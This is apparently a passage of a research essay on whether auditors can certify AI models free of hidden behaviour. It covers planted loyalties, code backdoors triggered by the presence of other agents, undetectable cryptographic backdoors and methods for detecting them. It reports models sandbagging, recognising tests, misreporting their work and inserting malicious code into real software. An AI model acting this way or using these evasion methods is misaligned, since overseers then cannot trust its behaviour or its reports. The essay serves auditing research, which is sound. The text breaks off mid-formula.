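At each level they tried five fixed techniques. The auditor could ask the model outright about its loyalties, write the first words of its answer and let it finish, or do the same with a supposedly private scratchpad. The auditor could also remove the chat format, so that the model simply continued a text, or let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each technique used ten prompts, sampled three times each, giving 30 completions for every combination of model, technique and level.

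At the first three levels, every technique scored zero on every model. A zero in 30 completions is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, so a single zero is weak evidence. But each model had 15 such zeros, and if its 450 completions were independent, the upper bound would fall below 1%. Each prompt ran three times, so the completions were not fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

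Detection began only when the auditor knew the politician's name:

| Technique, with the name known | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting a scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removing the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting the model write both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |

These are rates per completion. They add up to 21 hits in 450, and every model gave at least five, so an auditor who knew the name and ran all five techniques would have seen some hits, but might not have recognised them. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and about a third of its flags across all the models were wrong. Lamerton and Roger removed the wrong ones by comparing each flagged answer with their description of the planted loyalty, which a real auditor does not have. According to the judge's instructions,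 models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties to go along with a leading question, and an auditor cannot easily tell an invented confession from a real one.

They also used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and looks for misconduct. Petri ran 20 audits on each model at each level. At the first three levels, the loyal behaviour never appeared in its conversations, and it scored the loyal models about the same as the original ones. This was true even at the third level, where Petri had enough information to play a user with extreme views. The loyal models had learned to refuse such users if the users favoured any other politician, so Petri also had to guess the right name.

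An auditor could try every combination of name and condition. With 1,000 people and organisations, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, a person or program would have to judge a million conversations. Lamerton and Roger call brute-force search prohibitively expensive over even a moderately broad set of possibilities, and suggest starting with the most likely threats. A company that serves ten million requests a day could probably afford a million conversations, but an outside certifier might not. The search also finds nothing if it leaves out the right name or condition.

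The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger diluted their harmful examples with ordinary chats, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was harmful, Haiku gave its worst rating to seven conversations, five of which were harmful. At one in 16, it gave that rating to five, of which three were harmful, and at one in 32, to three, of which one was harmful. A sample of 100 at one in 32 should hold about three harmful conversations, so Haiku probably missed some, but a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. The models trained on the diluted data were even harder to catch from outside. When the auditor knew the name, no technique got more than one hit in 30 completions.

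This kind of screening needs data that a black-box auditor doesn't have, and Lamerton and Roger cite research in which harmless-looking training examples changed a model's behaviour. They also acknowledge that their samples were small, and that the loyalty was so narrow that it appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own test set, even when Petri was given full information.

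### Detection means little without a false-alarm rate

When given both the name and the condition, Petri drew out loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of its audits of the three models, from smallest to largest. Lamerton and Roger ran the same audits on the original models, which had no planted loyalty, and the smallest of these gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them. A small model with weak safeguards will sometimes encourage an angry user even if nobody trained it to be loyal, so an auditor relying only on these results would have picked the small original as the copy with the planted loyalty.

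Comparison with other names helped somewhat. When the auditor knew the condition and used the five fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model, the true politician drew hits in 18% of completions, while four other names drew hits in between 4% and 8%. The gap between those figures is the evidence of a loyalty, because the 18% alone would prove little.

An October 2026 experiment by Wang and Mannby, reported in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, bears more directly on the coding assistant. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write sound code when it appeared to be working alone, but to insert one security hole when the prompt implied that other AI agents would use its output. On programming tasks it had not seen in training, the model inserted a hole in 96% to 100% of runs when the prompt implied other agents, and in none when it appeared to be working alone. Telling the model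 that a human would review the code made almost no difference. If all of the certifier's 3,000 tasks read like requests from a single programmer, the assistant could pass every one and still have the same backdoor.

Wang and Mannby then used a current commercial model as a blind auditor. It received 36 unlabelled examples of the altered model's work, drawn from both kinds of setting, and had to decide whether that model was following a hidden policy. They repeated this ten times with different samples, and did the same for the unaltered model. The auditor answered "yes" in all ten runs for the altered model and in nine of ten for the unaltered one.

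A detection rate is worthless by itself, because an auditor that always answers "yes" detects every backdoor. Suppose 1,000 models are submitted for certification and ten of them have a backdoor like this one. At the rates Wang and Mannby measured, the auditor would flag all ten, along with 891 of the 990 clean models, so only about one flag in 90 would be correct. The certifier would then have to refuse all 901 flagged models or start overruling the auditor, and a certifier who gets used to overruling flags will overrule some correct ones.

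The auditor did better on a harder question, which was to name the trigger. It gave the right answer, the presence of other agents, in nine of ten runs on the altered model, and it never gave that answer in ten runs on the clean one. The difference is real, but ten runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. At that rate the auditor would wrongly flag about 256 of the 990 clean models. To show that the rate is below 1%, a researcher would need 299 clean runs without a false alarm, preferably on many different clean models, and Wang and Mannby tested only one. They describe the work as a proof of concept and note that their backdoor, which fires almost every time, leaves an unusually clear pattern. The 36 examples already included both kinds of setting, so somebody had thought of the right comparison before the auditor began.

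False alarms also affect what a certifier may conclude from an audit that finds nothing, which is the result on which a certificate would rest. Let d be the chance that the audit flags a model with a hidden behaviour and f the chance that it flags a clean one. An audit without a flag multiplies the odds that the model is hiding something by

(1 − d) / (1 − f).

When d and f are equal, the result is 1 and the certifier has learned nothing from the audit. This is true of an audit that flags no models, as Lamerton and Roger's did at the first three levels, and of one that flags 90% of all models. A pass from an audit that catches one hidden behaviour in six and never raises a false alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden behaviour by 0.83. A certifier who was 90% sure that the coding assistant was clean would become 91.5% sure, or 98.9% sure if the audit caught nine in ten with no false alarms.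 Both gains are far larger than the gain from the 3,000 random tasks for a trigger that occurs once in 50 million requests, but they apply only to the kinds of behaviour the audit has been shown to catch.

Measuring d and f requires both clean and altered models, and auditors who don't know beforehand which is which. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows how much care this requires. Its auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only query models that estimate medical risks, some of which had a planted flaw. The experimenters made sure a flawed model answered every query in the same form as its clean twin, even when a query failed. They also logged every call the auditor made and checked whether it had tried to look inside the query tool instead of querying the model.

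Experiments with human auditors rarely produce usable detection rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) involved ten models and one auditing team, which could not play again once it had learned the answers. Its researchers say that nobody can estimate a detection rate from it. Several techniques looked promising when the researchers tried them afterwards, knowing which models were sandbagging, but the researchers warn that this is weak evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge. A certifier assessing a supplier's claims for an audit tool should ask whether its successes came before or after the testers learned the answers.

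### When the model suspects a test

These experiments assume that the audited model responds to an auditor as it would to anyone else. Current commercial models often recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than expected.

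A safety test is less reliable when a model can distinguish it from normal use. Ivanov, who builds alignment evaluations, argues in an online discussion that a model which always expects a test is not so bad, because it would still behave the same way under test and in use. But there is evidence that models can tell the two apart. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes a study that translated the internal activity of models, including Claude Opus 4.6, into text. The study found unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, compared with less than 1% of normal use.

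The zero-failure bound from the 3,000 clean tasks assumes that testing matches real use. That assumption can fail even if every task is a perfect copy of a customer's request, because the assistant may suspect a test. In the worst case, it misbehaves only when it does not suspect one, so only the runs without suspicion are informative. If it suspects a test in 26% of tasks, 2,220 runs are informative, and the bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.13%. If it suspects a test in 96% of tasks, 120 runs are informative, and the bound is about 2.5%. At ten million requests a day, with hardly any suspicion in real use, a 2.5% bound allows for nearly a quarter of a million failures a day. The certifier would need about 75,000 tasks at that rate of suspicion to bring the bound back to 0.10%.

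The 96% may be too high for the assistant because it comes from alignment tests, which a model may find easier to recognise than routine programming tests. The certifier would also have trouble counting the informative runs, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did this in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing.

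However, a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks Claude, in its published principles, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and the bound would still hold for a model that did so, however often it guessed right. Anthropic's figures suggest that Mythos 5.2 does not quite manage this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes them from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's testing. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, investigators using interpretability tools linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models the share was between 32% and 36%. The choice might have been harmless, such as mentioning the suspicion to the user. cheema complains that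 Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the other results for it.

Outside experiments suggest the same, though none is large enough to settle the question. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, a forum post on about 32,000 runs of six models, found that test-like wording in a prompt predicted changes in how often the models refused, and did so better than mentions of testing in the models' written reasoning. The results are correlations, and no single added phrase had a clear effect after correction for the number of phrases tried.

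In a more direct test, peralice added one line about a benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less. A second result in the same post should worry a certifier more. On tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. On an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 did cheat, and peralice tentatively judges that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, a certifier using the tempting tasks would have recorded a threefold improvement that customers would not see. peralice at first took the few flagged runs for grader errors because the model's account of its work seemed so honest, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

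Suspicion of being tested can also accompany worse conduct. During a July 2026 security test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software used by real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated.

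If a certifier follows their advice, a failure still counts against a model that suspected it was being tested, but a pass counts for less than it used to. A better pass rate can also have more than one explanation. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenario, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause was better training or a better ability to recognise tests. Regulators had faced the same problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since all six systems that Hsu and Arnesen compared did worse in tests than in use. A certifier who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it.

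More realistic tests help. AISI built one that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in standard Petri audits. Removing the tendency from the model itself looks harder. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which awareness of tests rose even though researchers had filtered out every example that mentioned being tested.

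### Planted behaviour and behaviour nobody planned

Tests on model organisms may overstate or understate how hard it is to detect a fault that arises in ordinary training. Lamerton and Roger's models are probably harder to catch than most accidental faults, because ordinary training doesn't include near misses designed to narrow the trigger. Some detections also failed because the loyalty seldom appeared. In 300 Petri audits of the three models trained on diluted data, it appeared three times, always when Petri had been given both the name and the condition. A behaviour that rare outside the situations it was trained on would also do less harm, although Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker with better data could make it appear more reliably.

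Other model organisms are too easy to catch. *AuditBench* excludes models that confess when asked, because any auditor can catch them and they are a poor match for concealed misconduct. Wang and Mannby's backdoor fired almost every time, and a fault that appeared in 2% of suitable cases would leave much less of a pattern in 36 examples. The altered models in both experiments were also much smaller than the ones companies now sell. A more capable model might be better at spotting the auditor. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organisations in its reasoning and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It also took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to stay deployed.

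Audits have already missed misconduct that nobody planted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a batch that contained the fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

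Very few of the 481 million transcripts gave a model the opportunity, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. No tester had deliberately set up the combination of circumstances that triggered the behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Once it had the examples, it added tests aimed at them, including a misconfigured exercise that a model can't complete within the rules. Lamerton and Roger similarly found that auditors looking for planted loyalties did better after being told part of what to look for.

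Ordinary development also removes the faults that are easiest to find, because developers test a model throughout training and try to fix what they find. The faults that remain at certification are disproportionately those that the developers' tests don't reach. Even if nobody hid these faults, they can resemble the ones in Lamerton and Roger's models more than they resemble random accidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training, that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. For misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

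## Does access to the weights and training data settle the matter?

A certifier who can't find a trigger by querying the coding assistant can ask the developer for its weights, the parameters set during training. The weights determine how the model responds to every input, so any trigger must be encoded in them. The training data might also show how it got there. An auditor might still not recognise a trigger in either place, a problem that cryptographers have studied for some kinds of model and experimenters for others.

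### A trigger that only a key-holder can set off

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a guaranteed approval, triggered by a tiny change to their forms, without the bank noticing. It can do this with a digital signature.

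1. The company generates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key turns any message into a signature, and the public key lets anyone check that a signature fits its message.
2. It adds a checking routine to the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as the signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the original model decides as usual.
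4. For a paying customer, the company signs the application and writes the signature into details that nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the amount.

The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient tester who can only query the model will find even one input on which its output differs from the original's. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The construction works for a classifier produced by any training method.

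A signature is a stronger trigger than the 12-character password in the earlier example. Anyone who found the password in the weights could use it, but the routine that checks signatures contains only the public key, which can't produce them. An auditor could read the whole model, understand the routine and still be unable to trigger it, and seeing old triggers wouldn't help them make new ones. They would at least know the routine was there. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it from someone who inspects the weights, but they show that some versions fit into a network only four layers deep, which could be hard to spot inside a much larger one.

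"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also describes a backdoor that survives full inspection, for a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features is a method for training networks with one hidden layer. It draws the hidden layer's weights at random from a bell curve, applies a cosine to each weighted sum, and trains only the output layer. A dishonest supplier can run this method faithfully on the client's own data, but draw the "random" weights from a slightly different distribution built around a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input then flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the answer. No efficient algorithm can tell these weights from honest ones unless it can also solve lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to protect data from quantum computers. Because the supplier tampers only with the random numbers, a client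 who checked the data and the algorithm line by line would find nothing wrong.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds the more damaging observation that, in the lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key does. Although that backdoor is undetectable, it gives its owner nothing that an outsider couldn't get.

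Their own theorem, from July 2026, covers deep networks and gives the key-holder a provable advantage. The secret is again a vector, but adding it to an input produces a very different input with almost the same output. Clean networks of this type contain such pairs too, and nobody can efficiently find one without the key. The clean and backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing time could barely tell them apart. The theorem requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range. Developers of commercial language models normally train the first layer along with the rest, so the theorem doesn't cover the coding assistant.

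Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, allow any training method but assume that developers obfuscate every model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. With a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, a developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by also assuming that the attacker has a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions purely theoretical. A certifier can also respond to this theorem by refusing to certify obfuscated weights.

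| Result | What the inspector can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers to queries | Classifiers from any training method | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | All weights and training data | Cosine networks with one hidden layer | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU | All weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative sums | Finding a planted pattern in random data is hard |
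| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | Networks from any training method, then obfuscated | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other constraints | None for the hiding, hard lattice problems for the key's advantage |

None of the four results on full inspection covers a language model trained in the usual way and delivered as plain weights, so the question remains open for the coding assistant. That doesn't mean anyone knows how to inspect such a model thoroughly. The first result is much harder to get around, because a certifier limited to queries could never find a signature trigger, however well they chose the 3,000 tasks or however many they added.

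### What poisoned data can install, and what can be washed out

Most backdoors in experiments on language models enter through poisoned training data, and in theory a defender can learn what triggers them, given enough labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels training examples by pairing triggers with the bad response and all other inputs with a normal one. If the finished model gives the bad response to new triggers and behaves normally otherwise, then training has learned the rule from the examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. It follows that poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, perhaps because it depends on a secret cryptographic key.

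Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly, and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. For three published backdoors, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, the defenders' models again scored within a few points of the attackers'.

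The result applies only if the secret enters through the labels. It doesn't cover a developer who edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training, and Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route of this kind. Draguns and colleagues, for instance, built cryptographic routines directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The theorem also excludes training inputs that the attacker has designed around the secret. It should therefore reassure a certifier more about outsiders who slip ordinary poisoned examples into the developer's data than about the developer.

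Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one. The defender starts with representative examples of the trigger, which in practice come from red-teaming or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. For the assistant with the 12-character password, anyone with such examples would already have the password. Reconstruction is more useful when a trigger has many forms, such as a writing style, because an attacker can easily replace any examples the defender blocks.

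In one trial, Kaneko used no ready-made examples. An existing search tool proposed strings that might be part of the trigger, and the backdoored model's responses served as the labels. Defenders recovered triggers that required up to eight separate strings, though they usually needed more data than before, and most runs failed at ten strings. The tool searched for inputs that produced one known bad response, but an auditor often won't know what the bad response is.

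Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and has it add the two results. All three questions are random, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer for x and y. One round is right at least 61% of the time (0.85 cubed), and a majority vote over many rounds is almost always right. The method needs only query access and assumes nothing about the model beyond good average accuracy. But the correct answers must have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function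 of the input. It is hard to see how anyone could apply the method to a programming request, which would have to be split into random requests whose replies could be added up.

Further training is a cruder way to remove hidden behaviour from a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on one correct worked example of the task restored full performance in every model that had been holding back. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can block this by rebuilding any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, never changes it. A certifier who saw that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

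### Auditors with the weights in hand

In Marks and colleagues' audit game, the three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This is the most direct comparison of access levels among human auditors, and it favours access to the weights and data, but only one team lacked that access. Because the successful teams all had both, their results can't show how much each contributed.

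*AuditBench* repeats the comparison on a larger scale with an AI investigator. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, or opposition to AI regulation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model through ordinary chat, either alone or with one additional tool, then made ten guesses at the behaviour. With chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% and was black-box. A second model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text.

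White-box tools helped less, and only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3% across all models. The investigator sometimes underused a tool, couldn't separate its signal from noise, or had the right evidence but guessed wrong. A stronger investigator might do better in each case, so these results don't show the most that white-box auditing can achieve. They also don't include a false-alarm rate, because every model in the set had a hidden behaviour.

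*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested an auditing team on five models, three of them honest and two sandbagging on some tests. In 160 person-hours, using prompts, transcripts and probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity), the team classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it was allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

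The probes were more informative than the transcripts and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. They also raised false alarms, because the opposing team had taught some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that disturbed the readings. Access gave the auditors better evidence, but they had too few known clean models for comparison to calibrate it, so they found it hard to decide when to trust the probes.

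### Three detectors from autumn 2026

Three newer methods don't require the auditor to know the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a public model they believe to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns how the suspect model handles normal requests but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks at where they differ most.

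The test covered 12 suspect models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 518 groups of ten prompts. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts merely about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above normal, so an auditor reading the highest-ranked groups would have had a strong hint. In all eight models with backdoors, the actual trigger prompts scored about seven standard deviations or more above normal. Results were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of these the ten highest-ranked groups contained nothing relevant.

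The method produces a ranking for a person to read, and Haselhorst and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. By definition, about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% even for a clean model, and the auditor has to judge whether they mean anything. The auditor also needs the suspect model's weights, a clean public model similar enough to imitate it, and test prompts close to the trigger in meaning. No prompt is close in meaning to a random password, so the method would react if the test set happened to contain the password but wouldn't help an auditor find it.

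Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. In one version, the backdoor still fired on 48% of its triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just below the 5% threshold. It also fired on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have set it off, which would help an ordinary tester. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too strong, because an attacker might be content with a backdoor that works half the time, and they tried this on only one backdoor.

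In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues measure how easily a model picks up a suspected bad behaviour. They train it briefly on open examples of the behaviour while letting only a random share of its trainable parameters change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to show it everywhere. The test can't distinguish such a model from others if so few parameters can change that no model learns anything, or so many that every model learns equally well.

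One study tested five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by leaving out obvious risks or praising bad reasoning, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. After limited training on 450 examples, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its counterpart in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from their original, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour.

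One of Kane and colleagues' tests resembles the coding assistant case. Another group's large search had found prompts on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, falsely claims to have run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the model's parameters on examples of this, it showed the behaviour at 64% of the level it reached after full training. For two behaviours that the search had not found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

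To use this method on the coding assistant, a certifier would need permission to train it, a few hundred examples of the bad behaviour, and either a comparable clean model or some unrelated behaviours to compare against. The certifier wouldn't need to know the trigger, but would have to guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues do not establish false-alarm or miss rates. Separating 12 models out of 12 would be compatible with missing 22% of such models, and the seven from *AuditBench* were chosen because they displayed their behaviours clearly. The best share of parameters also varied between behaviours, and an auditor who tries eight shares and reports the widest gap will tend to find some gap even between two clean models.

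The third method deals with coding agents. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to carry out software tasks normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents also uploaded the user's credentials and didn't mention it in their replies. The paper tried several detection methods, including a weight audit that compares a suspect model with a benign twin trained identically from the same starting model, but without the poisoned examples. The auditor measures how far each model has moved from the starting model by the largest gap between their weight distributions. The poisoned model moved 2.2 times as far as its twin at the smaller size and 1.46 times as far at the larger.

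An auditor can't use a fixed distance as the threshold for suspicion, because the clean 8-billion-parameter twin had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model. Each model has to be compared with its own clean twin. Two comparisons are too few to establish a detection rate, and Pallakonda and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, which would require many clean twins to see how much they differ from one another. The auditor also needs the starting model and the developer's true training recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested what happens if the developer misstates the recipe. They knew which half of the data was poisoned and could leave it out, while a real auditor would have to find clean data of the same kind.

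Without a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, a certifier can't yet calculate how strongly a pass from any of these three methods indicates that a model is clean. Measuring these rates looks feasible. If a method raised no false alarms on 59 clean models, that would put its false-alarm rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Kane and colleagues used about an hour of GPU time for each training run on the largest models in the comparison of Gemma with two other open models. Finding 59 models that everyone agrees are clean may be harder.

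### Proofs about networks

A proof could in principle avoid the problems of sampling and detection. The auditor states a mathematical property and a range of inputs, and a program tries to prove from the network's arithmetic that the property holds for every input in the range. In 2017 Katz and colleagues did this for a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, which are still far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants. These tools usually prove that small changes to one particular image can't change its label.

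Part of the difficulty is that, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved, no efficient program can tell networks with one of their hidden backdoors from clean ones trained by the same method, even with full inspection. Small input changes can fool the backdoored networks, so an efficient program that approved only networks resistant to such changes would have to reject all of them and, unable to tell the difference, nearly all of the clean ones too. This argument doesn't rule out a slow program, but its running time limits the size of network it can handle.

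An easier approach is to change the model so that a guarantee becomes possible. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a wrapper that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. Small changes to the input then can't change the averaged answer much, whatever the supplier has hidden in the model. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers worse, and a supplier who knows the amount the user has chosen can build a backdoor that needs a bigger change. The approach suits numbers and images better than programming requests, where random changes to the text would often change the task.

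For the coding assistant, stating the property to be proved would be difficult, because "the code contains no security hole" is not easy to write as a formula, unlike "nearby images get the same label". A proof covering small variations on the 3,000 sampled tasks would also not cover any request containing the password, unless the certifier had happened to allow for 12 extra characters in the right place.

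### What the extra access lets an auditor sign

An auditor with the weights can say exactly which model they examined. They can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, and anyone who later has a copy can check that it matches. A black-box auditor can report only that a service gave certain answers on certain dates, and has to trust the developer that the same model produced all of them.

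Access to the weights also gives an auditor better evidence of what a model can do. A black-box auditor can report that the assistant failed at a dangerous task, but the assistant might have been holding back. An auditor who can train it can report that it still failed after training on correct solutions. This is considerably better evidence, because such training restored full performance in every sandbagging model in the game. Those models were locked with passwords, however, and the researchers warn that a model that holds back for reasons of its own could be harder to unlock.

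The auditor can also report a search for a specific behaviour. For the coding assistant, they could do limited finetuning on examples of deliberately insecure code and compare the results with those for a similar model. For now, the auditor can only report what they did, because nobody has measured the method's error rates. Once somebody has, the report could support limited assurance about insecure code. It would not support a claim that the model has no hidden behaviour, because the auditor would have tested only for the behaviours they thought of.

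An auditor who also has the training data can state how much of it they screened, by what method, and what they found. A clean result would be evidence against poisoning, but no evidence that the developer hadn't edited the weights or chosen the random numbers used in training, since neither changes the data.

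## What did earlier certificates miss?

Certifiers in other industries have examined chips, lottery machines, cars and firewalls for decades, often with access to the full design. In the four cases below, a certified or officially verified product turned out to have a serious fault, and enough is public to compare what the examiners looked at with where the fault was.

### Eighty evaluations and one slow calculation

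Infineon, a German chipmaker, sells secure elements, small chips that store secret keys and sign messages without revealing the keys. Other companies build them into bank cards, identity documents and the YubiKey, a USB key for logging in to accounts. Manufacturers usually have such chips certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory examines the product and a public body, such as Germany's information security office BSI, issues the certificate. The laboratory's search for weaknesses has five grades. At the top grade, the certificate attests that the chip resists attackers with high "attack potential", a score that combines factors such as skill, time and equipment.

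Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to get the secret key out of a YubiKey. The chip signs messages by a common method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a fresh secret number k and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

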